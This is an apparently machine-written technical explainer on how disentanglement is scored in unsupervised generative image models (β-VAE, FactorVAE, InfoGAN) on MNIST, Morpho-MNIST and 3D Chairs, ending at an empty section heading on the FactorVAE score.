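# Measuring disentanglement in unsupervised generative models: the scores used on MNIST and 3D Chairs and what they can show

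## What disentanglement means and which models are scored

A generative image model learns from a collection of images and can then turn a short list of numbers, called latent variables, into a new image of the same kind. Researchers call the model disentangled when each latent variable controls only one property of the image. An unsupervised model must learn to do this from the images alone, without labels for the properties.

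With a disentangled model, a user could make a handwritten 7 lean further to the right by increasing one number, without changing its width or stroke thickness. Another number would widen it. For a chair seen from the front left, one number would rotate it and another would broaden the seat, each leaving the rest of the chair the same. An entangled model may be able to produce all of these images too, but the user would have to change several numbers together, in proportions that nobody knows beforehand. Changing just one might both rotate the chair and replace its legs with different ones.

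Slant, width and viewing angle are examples of factors of variation, or factors, which are properties that differ between the images in a collection. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) adopt a 2013 definition of disentanglement, in which a change in one latent variable corresponds to a change in one factor and has little effect on the others. They acknowledge that this is simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the scores, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) report that there is still no unanimously accepted definition.

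A generator network maps latent variables to an image, and an encoder network maps an image to latent variables. Some models have both, and others have only a generator.

The oldest way to look for disentanglement is the latent traversal, a row of images made by changing one latent variable in steps while the others stay fixed. The row can start from a real image if the model has an encoder, and otherwise starts from random numbers. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) started from real images and moved one latent variable at a time between −3 and 3. If only the slant changes along a row, that is a good sign, but one row is not enough to compare two models reliably. Kim and Mnih point out that this would take many rows, covering several starting images, points in training and seeds (a seed fixes the random choices of a training run), and that human judgement of the rows is slow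 and subjective. They also concede that in 2018 there was no other method for data whose true factors are unknown.

### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the models and several of the scores use two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$ measures the uncertainty about the value of a variable $X$, in nats because the logarithm is natural. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces that uncertainty.

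Suppose half the digits in a collection lean left and half lean right, and the sign of a latent variable predicts the direction correctly 90% of the time, whichever sign it has. The entropy of the direction is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. The entropy that remains once the sign is known is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1$, about 0.33 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.37 nats, or 53% of the original entropy. A latent variable that is right 90% of the time can therefore score much lower on a measure based on information than on one based on accuracy.

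### The term that should disentangle

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder together with a generator, usually called the decoder. For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent variable, which define a distribution $q(z|x)$. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from values $z$ drawn from this distribution. The objective rewards good reconstruction and subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q(z|x)$ and a fixed prior $p(z)$, a standard normal distribution in which all latent variables are independent. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

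β-VAE changes one thing, the weight on that divergence:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big), \qquad \beta > 1$$

With $\beta = 1$, the $\beta$-VAE is the plain VAE. Higgins and colleagues hypothesized that when a model's latent variables have limited capacity and are pushed to be independent, the most efficient encoding gives each independent factor its own latent variable. They expected blurrier reconstructions as a result.

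Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, took the term apart. Averaged over the collection, it is a sum of three:

$$I(x;z) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of the latent variables over all images. The first part is the information that the latent variables hold about the image. The middle part, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the latent variables are independent of one another across the collection. The last keeps each latent variable close to its prior. A large β presses on all three, and pressing on the first discards information about the image, which is how Kim and Mnih account for the poor reconstructions.

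The obvious remedy is to press on the middle part only, and two groups arrived at it. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts an extra $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\|\prod_j q(z_j))$. The total correlation is hard to compute directly, so they train an additional network, a discriminator, to tell genuine latent vectors from vectors whose entries come from different images, and they estimate the total correlation from its output. The β-TCVAE of Chen, Li and colleagues puts a weight β on the same term and estimates it from each training batch by a weighting formula, with no additional network. The objectives are equivalent, but the weights are offset by one, because FactorVAE's γ comes on top of the total correlation already inside the VAE objective: a γ of 35 corresponds to a β of 36. (The β of a β-VAE is a different thing again, since it multiplies all three parts.)

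Low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih note that an encoder that ignores the image and always returns the prior has zero total correlation, but its latent variables carry no information about the image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random numbers into images, a discriminator tries to tell these from real ones, and each network trains against the other. Nothing in this contest restricts how the generator uses its random numbers, so a plain GAN has no disentangling term at all. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, added one. They split the generator's input into ordinary noise $z$ and a few latent variables $c$ called codes, and they reward

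$$\lambda\, I\big(c\,;\,G(z,c)\big)$$

the mutual information between the codes and the generated image $G(z,c)$. Computing it exactly would require the true distribution of codes given an image. InfoGAN instead trains another network, $Q$, to guess the codes from the image, and the quality of its guesses gives a lower bound on the mutual information. $Q$ shares most of its layers with the discriminator and so costs little, and it can double as a makeshift encoder.

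InfoGAN increases mutual information between the image and the codes, while β-VAE reduces it between the image and the latent variables. These effects are compatible because the two quantities refer to different distributions, but Kim and Mnih took the difference as a hint that disentangling might not require the penalty on $I(x;z)$.

Most later disentanglement work on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, refers back to a 2016 experiment by Chen, Duan and colleagues. They gave InfoGAN a ten-way code and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. The mutual information bound for the ten-way code soon reached 2.30 nats, or $\ln 10$, the maximum for such a code. Changing this code usually changed the digit, and matching each of its ten values to a digit gave a classifier with a 5% error rate. One continuous code changed the digits' slant from left to right, and the other controlled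 their width. Both effects continued when the codes were extended to −2 and 2, beyond the training range.

The 5% figure applies only to the ten-way code, and the evidence for the two continuous codes is a set of traversals. These are less clean than the labels "rotation" and "width" suggest, because the generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness as the codes changed. Chen, Duan and colleagues considered this a strength, since the digits still looked natural. On a strict reading of the definition it is a small failure, because one latent variable changed two factors, but nobody can tell how small without measuring thickness. The choice of codes also relied on some knowledge of the data, since a ten-way code suits a dataset with ten digit classes. Higgins and colleagues criticised InfoGAN for being sensitive to such choices.

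### Modular, compact, explicit

"Disentangled" bundles together several properties that can come apart. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, name three:

- Modularity: each latent variable carries information about at most one factor.
- Compactness: only one latent variable, or very few, carries each factor.
- Explicitness: a simple rule, such as a linear one, recovers the factors from the whole set of latent variables.

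For example, suppose slant $s$ and width $w$ are independent, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the model has two latent variables.

| First latent variable | Second latent variable | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, wrong in a quarter of images | $s$, wrong in another random quarter | yes | no | no |
| $s + w$ | random noise | no | yes | no |
| $s + w$ | $s - w$ | no | no | yes |
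| $s$ | $w$ | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, neither latent variable mixes factors, but both encode slant imperfectly and neither encodes width. In the second, a single latent variable encodes both factors as their sum. That sum is zero for half of all images, and a zero doesn't distinguish a narrow digit leaning right from a wide one leaning left. In the third row, slant can be recovered exactly, because half the sum of the two latent variables is $s$, but each latent variable responds to both factors and each factor is spread across both latent variables.

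The third row also shows why independence is not enough. If slant and width followed bell curves of equal spread instead of coin tosses, $s + w$ and $s - w$ would be statistically independent, with a total correlation of zero, but they would still mix slant and width as much as before. Higgins and colleagues make this point more generally about older methods such as principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions in the data that need not line up with any factor.

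Eastwood and Williams (2018) independently proposed nearly the same three properties in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, calling them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A column of their scores headed "disentanglement" therefore refers only to modularity. Their ideal is the last row of the table, up to reordering and rescaling. If the model has more latent variables than there are factors, the spare ones should be "dead", meaning that they carry no information about any factor.

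Researchers disagree about whether the definition of disentanglement should include compactness. Ridgeway and Mozer would leave it out, and they use an angle as their example. On a single scale from 0° to 360°, the nearly identical orientations 1° and 359° lie at opposite ends. The pair $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$ keeps them close together but uses two latent variables for one factor. The direction a chair faces is also an angle. Eastwood and Williams found a similar encoding with rendered images of a teapot, where several latent variables resembled sines and cosines of the viewing angle. A model may therefore score low on compactness on 3D Chairs because it encodes rotation sensibly. It seems fairer to treat a low score there as a reason to examine the encoding than as a fault.

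### The image collections

Researchers developed most of the scores on datasets of computer-generated images. A program drew each image from a list of factor values, so the value of every factor is known. The two most common datasets are dSprites and 3D Shapes. dSprites, which Kim and Mnih call 2D Shapes, has 737,280 black-and-white images, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. 3D Shapes has 480,000 colour images, one for every combination of 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 orientations and 10 colours each for floor, wall and object. Researchers can hold one factor fixed, vary all the others, and see how the latent variables change.

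The images in 3D Chairs are labelled only with their chair model and viewing direction. In *Seeing 3D chairs* (2014), Aubry, Maturana and colleagues downloaded over two thousand computer models of chairs from a public online library and kept 1,393 after removing poor models and ones that were not chairs. They rendered each on a white background from 62 viewpoints, producing 86,366 images. *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks* (2014) describes the viewpoints as 31 azimuths (angles around the chair), about 11° apart, at elevations of 20° and 30°. That work used only 809 of the chair models, after removing near-duplicates, recoloured copies and low-quality models, which gives 50,158 images at 62 views per model. Anyone comparing two results on 3D Chairs should check which version each used.

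The chair label is an identity number and does not describe the width of the seat or the style of the legs. This is probably why Kim and Mnih list the collection among those with unknown factors, while *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2019) lists it among those with known azimuth and elevation.

MNIST has even less labelling. Its 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side, are labelled only from 0 to 9, because its makers built it to test digit recognition. No label records slant, width or thickness. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced every digit back to its source in an older database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and recovered further details, including an identifier for the writer. The writer's identity does not determine a digit's slant, so anyone who wants a value for slant has to measure it from the pixels.

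## Measuring slant, width, height and brightness in MNIST digits

Castro and colleagues wrote a procedure, Morpho-MNIST, that measures the style of a digit from its pixels, and they released the code. For each image, it measures stroke length, stroke thickness, slant, width and height. They chose these five because the attributes are largely independent and can be estimated robustly even at MNIST's low resolution. They expected more intricate measurements to be noisy and to overlap with these. *LeapFactual* (2025), which presents a method for explaining image classifiers, applies the code to digits and adds area as a measurement.

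### From pixels to a skeleton

In a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, a stroke can be two, three or four pixels wide but nothing in between, so measurements would come in coarse jumps. The procedure therefore starts by enlarging the image:

1. Enlarge the image, for example four times to 112 by 112 pixels, with smooth interpolation.
2. Make every pixel either black or white, with a threshold at half the image's own intensity range. This is 128 for most images. A faint digit gets a lower threshold and so doesn't disappear.
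3. For every pixel inside the stroke, compute the distance to the nearest edge. The result is a distance transform.
4. Keep only the ridges of the distance transform, which are the points equally far from two or more edge points. They form the skeleton, a thin line along the middle of the stroke.

The skeleton approximates the path of the pen. Stroke length is the sum of the distances between neighbouring skeleton pixels. A horizontal run of ten pixels has a length of 9, and a diagonal run of ten has a length of $9\sqrt{2}$, or about 12.7. Counting pixels would give 10 for both, so the same stroke would seem to change length when it turned. (A pen that goes over a line twice still leaves only one skeleton, so the number describes the shape on the paper better than the movement of the hand.)

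Stroke thickness is twice the average distance from a skeleton pixel to the nearest edge, because that distance is half the local width of the stroke. If the average is 6 enlarged pixels, the stroke is 12 enlarged pixels thick, or 3 pixels at the original size. Thickness varies partly because writers used different pens and pressed more or less hard, and partly because the original scans were rescaled by different factors to make MNIST.

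### Slant

Slant comes from the second-order moments of the image, which describe how the ink spreads around its centre. Let $x_{ij}$ be the intensity of the pixel in column $i$, counted from the left, and row $j$, counted from the top, and let $\bar\imath$ and $\bar\jmath$ be the coordinates of the centre of the ink. Then

$$S_{12} = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}(i-\bar\imath)(j-\bar\jmath), \qquad S_{22} = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}(j-\bar\jmath)^2, \qquad \alpha = \arctan\!\left(-\frac{S_{12}}{S_{22}}\right)$$

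The ratio $S_{12}/S_{22}$ is the slope of a least-squares line through the ink, which is the number of columns the ink shifts right per row down. The minus sign makes $\alpha$ positive for digits that lean to the right.

Here is a tiny image of a leaning stroke, with five pixels of intensity 1:

```
row 1   . . #
row 2   . . #
row 3   . # .
row 4   # . .
row 5   # . .
```

The centre is at column 2, row 3. From top to bottom, the pixels' column deviations are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and their row deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. The products add up to $S_{12} = -2-1+0-1-2 = -6$, and the squared row deviations add up to $S_{22} = 4+1+0+1+4 = 10$. The slant is $\arctan(0.6)$, or about 31° to the right.

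This angle describes a shear, in which each row of the image slides sideways. A rotation turns the whole digit, and Castro and colleagues give a different formula for it, $\tfrac{1}{2}\arctan\big(2S_{12}/(S_{22}-S_{11})\big)$, where $S_{11}$ is the spread of the ink across columns. For the single stroke above, the two formulas nearly agree, giving a slant of 31° and a long axis 31.7° from the vertical. They give different angles when the shape is wide. Adding an identical stroke four columns to the right doubles both $S_{12}$ and $S_{22}$, so the slant is still 31°, but the long axis of the pair is 20.3° above the horizontal. Readers should therefore check the formulas before comparing one paper's "rotation" scores with another's "slant" scores. Chen and colleagues labelled one of InfoGAN's codes "rotation" after looking at digits that leaned left and right, but a leaning 1 can look either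 rotated or slanted.

The slant formula responds to the digit's shape as well as to how the writer slants it, which is a problem for scoring. For example, consider an upright 7 on the same small grid, with a bar across columns 1 to 3 of the top row and a vertical stem below the bar's right end. The bar puts extra ink at the top left, so the formula gives a slant of −15°, as if the 7 leaned backwards. Measured slant therefore depends partly on which digit it is, so even a latent variable that encodes only the digit class will carry some information about it.

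### Width and height

An upright box around a digit gets wider when the digit leans, so the box's width doesn't measure the digit's width alone. The tiny stroke above is one pixel thick but occupies three columns. At a realistic size, a stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 high, slanted by an angle $\alpha$, needs a box $3 + 20\tan\alpha$ pixels wide, which is 6.5 pixels at 10°, 10.3 at 20° and 14.5 at 30°. With this measure, a latent variable that controlled slant perfectly and changed nothing else would seem to control width too, and the measurement error would lower the model's disentanglement score.

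Castro and colleagues use a parallelogram instead, with horizontal top and bottom edges and sides that lean at the digit's own angle $\alpha$. To find the height, they sweep a horizontal line down the image and place the top edge where the line has passed 1% of the ink and the bottom edge where it has passed 99%. They find the width the same way, with a leaning line that moves from left to right. Each pair of edges encloses 98% of the ink. In a digit of 100 equally bright stroke pixels, this trims about one pixel's worth of ink from each side, so a single stray pixel can't stretch the parallelogram.

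Sweeping with a leaning line is the same as replacing the column number $i$ with $i + j\tan\alpha$. For the five pixels of the tiny stroke, $\tan\alpha$ is 0.6 and the new positions are 3.6, 4.2, 3.8, 3.4 and 4.0. They span 0.8 columns, down from 2 for the original positions. The span isn't zero because the stroke isn't quite straight.

Height varies little in MNIST because its makers scaled the digits to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels. Most digits are taller than wide, so they fill the box from top to bottom. The minority that were wider than tall in the original scans ended up shorter. A model trained on plain MNIST therefore has little height variation to learn from, which may explain a low score for height.

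### Brightness

The threshold in step 2 removes almost all information about brightness, because it depends on each image's own intensity range. A digit and a copy at half the intensity therefore produce the same black-and-white shape. A brightness factor needs a separate definition, and two simple definitions give very different factors.

The easier measure of brightness is the mean intensity over all 784 pixels. This equals the stroke's mean brightness multiplied by the share of the image it covers, so it rises with stroke thickness and length. For example, a digit with 100 stroke pixels at an intensity of 0.8 on a black background has a whole-image mean of $100 \times 0.8 / 784 = 0.102$. If a thicker pen makes the stroke cover 200 pixels at the same intensity, that mean doubles to 0.204, while the mean over stroke pixels alone stays at 0.8. A latent variable that controls only thickness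 would therefore be scored as controlling brightness, and an 8 would count as brighter than a 1 in the same ink because its stroke is longer.

The mean over stroke pixels is better but still depends partly on thickness, because the edges of MNIST strokes are grey. A stroke with an intensity of 1.0 in the middle and 0.6 in the outermost pixel on each side has a mean of 0.84 if it is five pixels wide and 0.89 if it is seven.

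Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, use the median instead. They run the Morpho-MNIST steps to find which pixels belong to the digit, then define intensity as the median value of those pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255. In the example, the median is 1.0 for both widths. The median fails for very thin strokes, where most pixels are edge pixels. At three pixels wide, the example has a median of 0.6, which is lower than its mean of 0.73. The median still seems the best of these definitions for most digits, and it has a practical advantage because several later studies used the same dataset design. If a paper scores a "brightness" factor without saying which definition it used, readers can't tell whether the score concerns ink or area.

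### Digits with known settings

Researchers can also set a factor instead of measuring it. Castro and colleagues supplied operations that make a digit thinner or thicker by a fixed proportion. Pawlowski and colleagues extended these to reach a chosen thickness, using the ratio between the target and measured thickness to calculate how much to grow or shrink the stroke. To set intensity, they scaled the whole image so that its median matched the target and clipped values to between 0 and 255. They checked that the operations worked by comparing the targets with values measured afterwards.

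Their dataset has a deliberate link between the two factors, because they built it to test causal models. They draw the thickness $t$ at random, with a mean of 2.5 pixels, and compute the intensity from it:

$$i = 64 + 191\,\sigma(0.5\,\epsilon + 2t - 5)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. With the noise at zero, a digit 1.5 pixels thick has an intensity of 87, one of 2.5 pixels has 160 and one of 3.5 pixels has 232. Two later papers extended the design. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) includes the digit class as a further variable, and *Learning Structural Causal Models from Ordering* (2024) includes the digit's angle.

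The causal link between thickness and brightness makes the dataset awkward for scoring disentanglement, since a model could reasonably use one latent variable for "thick and bright". *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) illustrates two ways to make a digit brighter. One method keeps the link and makes the digit thicker as well. Another breaks the link and changes only the intensity, which produces bright, unusually thin digits that are rare in the dataset. Disentanglement requires breaking the link, but little in the dataset would lead an unsupervised model to do so. A better disentanglement test would keep the operations that set the two factors but draw thickness and intensity independently.

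The same approach works for geometric factors. Detlefsen and Hauberg (2019), in *Explicit Disentanglement of Appearance and Perspective in Generative Models*, rotated each MNIST digit by a random angle of up to 20° either way and shifted it by up to 3 pixels along each axis. One of their ways of describing such changes separates rotation from shear, as above. Random changes are independent of the digit's other properties, whereas natural variation in handwriting may not be. But the known angle is only the added rotation. If a digit already leaned 10° to the right and the program turned it 15° to the left, the record contains only the 15°, so a researcher who wants the final tilt still has to measure it.

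A score does not have to use the exact value of a known factor that has been added. Detlefsen and Hauberg treated the MNIST factors as discrete when they scored their models, using a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of the usual regression. Their best model, which has a built-in spatial transformation, scored 0.884, compared with 0.579 for a plain VAE. These scores give little information about how closely any latent variable followed the angle in degrees.

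### Encoding real digits and measuring generated ones

A researcher can relate the measured attributes to the latent variables in two ways. In the encoder direction, the researcher passes real test images through the encoder and compares the latent values with those images' attributes. In the generator direction, the researcher chooses latent values, generates images from them and measures the attributes of those images.

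The encoder direction works for any dataset with known factor values, and most disentanglement scores use it. But it evaluates only the encoder, and a model's encoder and generator can behave differently. For example, Castro and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels. When they gave it thicker digits, its reconstructions were consistently thinner than the originals. Someone who wanted to use the decoder to draw thick digits would have had to measure its output to discover the problem.

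This matters even more for a GAN. InfoGAN would have to rely on the network $Q$ to encode images, and a poor $Q$ could give a well-disentangled generator a poor score. Measuring generated images avoids this problem. Castro and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had assessed disentanglement this way. They suggest that the method would also work on dSprites, where a shape's position and size can be computed from simple moments even if the image is blurry.

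The generator direction requires images good enough to measure, because the procedure will return a meaningless width and height even for a shapeless blur. To check for this, Castro and colleagues propose measuring a large sample of generated digits and comparing the joint distribution of the attributes with that of real test digits. They tried it on 10,000 samples each from a β-VAE with 64 latent variables, a GAN with 64 and a GAN with two. The maximum mean discrepancy, which should be near zero when the distributions match, was 0.0008 for the β-VAE and 0.0015 for the larger GAN, both within the range of chance (p = 0.31 and 0.19). For the two-variable GAN it was 0.0089, with a p-value that rounds to zero, and the digits were visibly less varied. Passing this test doesn't prove that the images are good, because it covers only the measured attributes, but failing it is a good reason to distrust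 any disentanglement score computed from those samples.

Recent work uses both directions, mostly for models that receive factor values or labels during training and so are not unsupervised. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) applies the encoder direction to whole groups of latent variables. One group should contain the information for the main task, and another should contain the information about a confounder, a property that happens to correlate with the right answer. On Morpho-MNIST, an ordinary baseline's task group still contained considerable information about the confounder. Methods that explicitly penalised dependence between the groups separated them best.

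To test the generator, Pawlowski and colleagues had their models generate digits of a given thickness and intensity, then measured both properties in the images. The model whose image generator ignored the two values missed the targets, and the two models that used them came about equally close. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) reports errors in slant, thickness and intensity after changing one property of a digit.

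Both this paper and *LeapFactual* express the errors relative to the true value. That is sensible for thickness but misleading for slant, which is often close to zero. An error of 1° counts as 100% for a digit that should lean 1°, but only 5% for one that should lean 20°. An error in degrees would be easier to interpret.

### Partial correlation

A table of attributes and latent values still has to become a statement about which latent variable does what. The simplest tool would be the ordinary correlation between each latent variable and each attribute. Castro and colleagues use the partial correlation, which measures the linear relationship between a latent variable and an attribute after removing the linear effect of all the other latent variables. For latent variable $c_i$ and attribute $y_j$ it is

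$$r_{c_i y_j \cdot \mathbf{c}_{-i}} = -\frac{P_{1,\,i+1}}{\sqrt{P_{11}\;P_{i+1,\,i+1}}}$$

where $P$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of $(y_j, c_1, \dots, c_D)$. The attribute comes first in this list, so $c_i$ has position $i+1$. The result lies between −1 and 1. One computes a new matrix $P$ for each attribute.

Suppose two latent variables each have an ordinary correlation of 0.8 with slant, and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The partial correlation of each with slant is then

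$$\frac{0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.9^2)}} \approx 0.31$$

Either latent variable alone gives a lot of information about slant, but neither adds much once the other is known. A value near zero in the table can therefore mean that a latent variable is entangled with others rather than unrelated to the attribute. This ambiguity mostly disappears in the generator direction, because the researcher can draw the latent variables independently of one another.

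Partial correlations can also be large when two latent variables share an attribute. If slant is exactly the sum of two independent latent variables with equal spread, each has an ordinary correlation of 0.71 with slant and a partial correlation of 1. A single large value is therefore no evidence that only one latent variable encodes slant. The reader has to compare the values for all the latent variables in the attribute's row of the table. One large value among small ones suggests a compact encoding, while two large values suggest that the model has split the attribute.

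Reading down a column to see whether one latent variable affects several attributes is less reliable, because the values are normalised separately for each attribute. A 0.6 for slant and a 0.6 for height are therefore not on the same scale.

Partial correlation also misses nonlinear relationships. If digits were narrow at both ends of a latent variable's range and wide in the middle, the variable would control width but have a partial correlation with it near zero. Castro and colleagues therefore also report the mutual information gap (MIG), which captures nonlinear relationships. MIG measures compactness. For each attribute, it is the difference between the mutual information of the most informative latent variable and that of the second most informative, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. The overall MIG is the average over all attributes.

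### Three trained InfoGANs

Castro and colleagues tested these measurements on three InfoGANs, each with a ten-way code, $c_1$, and some further codes. They trained each model for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 64 images. They didn't tune any settings because they wanted to demonstrate the measurements, not to get the best possible model. For the encoder direction, they used $Q$'s predictions, taking the most probable value of the ten-way code and the mean of each continuous code. They turned the ten-way code into ten yes-or-no variables for the partial correlations. For the generator direction, they drew 1,000 sets of codes and measured the resulting digits.

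| Model | Further codes | Training images | Overall MIG, encoder direction | Overall MIG, generator direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-A | two continuous | plain MNIST | 0.0582 | 0.0641 |
| InfoGAN-B | three continuous | plain, thinned and thickened | 0.1748 | 0.1762 |
| InfoGAN-C | two continuous, two binary | plain, swollen and fractured | 0.0507 | not reported |

InfoGAN-A has the same codes as the model with which Chen and colleagues produced their well-known traversals of slant and width. In this new training run, the continuous code $c_3$ carried most of the slant. In 2016 it was $c_2$, but the two codes start out interchangeable, so the change in numbering is not meaningful. One value of the ten-way code corresponded to the digit 1, which is narrower than other digits and has a shorter stroke. Thickness was highly entangled. Chen and colleagues had noticed by eye, in a different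 trained model, that thickness changed along with the codes, and this measurement is consistent with that. The overall MIG of 0.0582 is very low for a type of model that people often cite as an example of successful disentanglement, but it is an average over five attributes, and the model had only two continuous codes to cover them.

For InfoGAN-B, Castro and colleagues made thickness more prominent by mixing plain, thinned and thickened digits in equal parts. Thinning reduced stroke thickness by about 70%, and thickening doubled it. They chose at random which digits to change, so the changes were unrelated to slant or digit class. They also gave the model one more continuous code. The model used $c_3$ mainly for thickness and $c_4$ mainly for slant, although the caption of one traversal figure in the paper swaps the two. The MIG for thickness was much higher than in InfoGAN-A, and the overall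 MIG tripled.

Both models are InfoGANs, so this tripling isn't evidence of a better method. The training data, the test data and the number of codes all changed between them, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The results support only the conclusion that InfoGAN can give a factor its own code when the factor varies a lot and independently of the others and the model has a spare code, and that the measurements can detect this.

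The thickness code $c_3$ in InfoGAN-B was also associated with height, probably partly because of the digits and the measurements. Thicker digits tend to be taller, in part because the thickening grows the stroke outwards on all sides. Doubling a 3-pixel stroke adds 1.5 pixels above the digit and 1.5 below, so a digit 20 pixels tall becomes 23 pixels tall. That is a large change in a collection where height otherwise varies little. No generator could make realistic thick digits from this collection and keep their height constant, so this link lowers a score without reflecting a flaw in the model.

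The other imperfection is that the ten-way code $c_1$ captured a noticeable part of the slant, which made the MIG for slant lower than the one for thickness. Castro and colleagues don't explain this. The effect seen in the upright 7 may be part of the cause. If the slant formula gives different digits different typical values, a code for the digit class must be informative about slant.

For both InfoGAN-A and InfoGAN-B, Castro and colleagues found that the tables of partial correlations for encoded test images and for generated digits were mostly indistinguishable. They take this as a sign that both networks handle the shape attributes consistently. InfoGAN's training makes such agreement likely, because $Q$ learns to recover the codes from the generator's own images. It would be risky to expect the same from a GAN whose encoder was trained afterwards.

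InfoGAN-C tested whether the measurements can reveal a failure. A third of its training images were plain digits. The others had either a local swelling, which distorts the stroke around a random point on the skeleton, or three fractures, each a gap 1.5 pixels wide. Castro and colleagues added two binary codes, hoping one would represent swelling and the other fractures, but neither did. The labels for swelling and fractures had low MIG values, the overall MIG was 0.0507, and even the ten-way code seemed less disentangled than in the other two models.

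The images contained enough information to separate altered digits from plain ones, since a convolutional network trained with labels did so with 97.5% accuracy. The task was far from trivial, as a nearest-neighbour classifier reached only 65.1%, slightly worse than always answering "altered". But InfoGAN had no labels, and its objective rewards a binary code for capturing any recognisable two-way difference between images. The design may also have made the task harder than intended. Two binary codes have four combinations, but each image was plain, swollen or fractured, and none was both swollen and fractured. If the codes are independent, the model has to assign some kind of image to the fourth combination, although nothing in the collection matches it.

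Castro and colleagues warn that all these findings concern specific trained models and may not hold for InfoGAN in general, for other datasets or even for another run of the same set-up. For example, InfoGAN-C did not capture the fractures, but a second run with a different seed might have.

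## Scores that hold one factor fixed

Partial correlation and MIG measure relationships across a whole collection of varied images. The two scores in this section are based on which latent variables stay nearly constant across images that share one factor and differ in everything else. Among images with the same slant, for example, a disentangled model's slant variable should hardly change, while its other latent variables vary as usual.

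### The BetaVAE score

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score in the same paper as the β-VAE. It needs an encoder and a list of $K$ factors:

1. Choose one factor at random, such as slant.
2. Draw $L$ pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same slant, and all their other factors are random.
3. Encode every image, using the mean that the encoder outputs, and take the absolute difference within each pair for each latent variable.
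4. Average these differences over the $L$ pairs. The result is a list with one number per latent variable, and the right answer for this list is "slant".
5. Repeat many times and train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from the list.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on new lists. A classifier that guesses at random gets $1/K$.

Suppose slant, width and height are independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each of three latent variables copies a different factor. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so the list of average differences is about (0, 1/3, 1/3) when slant is fixed, (1/3, 0, 1/3) when width is fixed and (1/3, 1/3, 0) when height is fixed. Any sensible classifier can separate these lists. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear one because a more powerful classifier might disentangle the latent variables itself.

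The score was tested on dSprites with four factors (horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation), so chance was 25%. A β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23% and a plain VAE 61.58%. An untrained VAE scored 44.14% and the raw pixels 45.75%, so a score in the forties doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Principal component analysis scored 84.9%, well above the plain VAE.

The reported figures also overstate how well the models typically scored. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores. They did this to remove a few runs that had failed to train properly, but as many as five of the ten copies could have been poor without affecting the result.

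### Three objections

Kim and Mnih first object that the score depends on how the classifier is trained. When they scored one fixed β-VAE, the score kept rising the longer they trained the classifier. They stopped at 10,000 training steps because an evaluation of that length already took about half an hour on a graphics processor.

They also object to the linear classifier, because it can recognise a factor from a combination of latent variables when no single one encodes it. Carbonneau and colleagues later confirmed this problem with a representation of eight factors in which every latent variable was an equal mixture of two factors. The BetaVAE score was still perfect. Fixing a factor reduced the differences in two latent variables, and since each factor had its own pair, the classifier only had to learn which pair belonged to which factor. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia,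 Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives another example, with three factors and three latent variables, in which the score is 0.9967 even though each latent variable copies one of two factors, chosen by a coin toss for every image.

The objection that Kim and Mnih consider most important is that a model can miss one factor completely and still score 100%. In the three-factor example, remove the latent variable for height. The lists now have only two entries: (0, 1/3) for slant, (1/3, 0) for width and (1/3, 1/3) for height. The classifier can compute three numbers from the entries $d_1$ and $d_2$,

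$$\text{slant: } -d_1, \qquad \text{width: } -d_2, \qquad \text{height: } -\tfrac{1}{6},$$

and pick the factor with the largest. This rule is linear and always right. It identifies height by elimination, because neither of the other factors has stayed still. Kim and Mnih show a real case, a β-VAE trained on dSprites that used three latent variables for the two positions and size. It ignored rotation and scored 100% on the four factors.

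### The FactorVAE score

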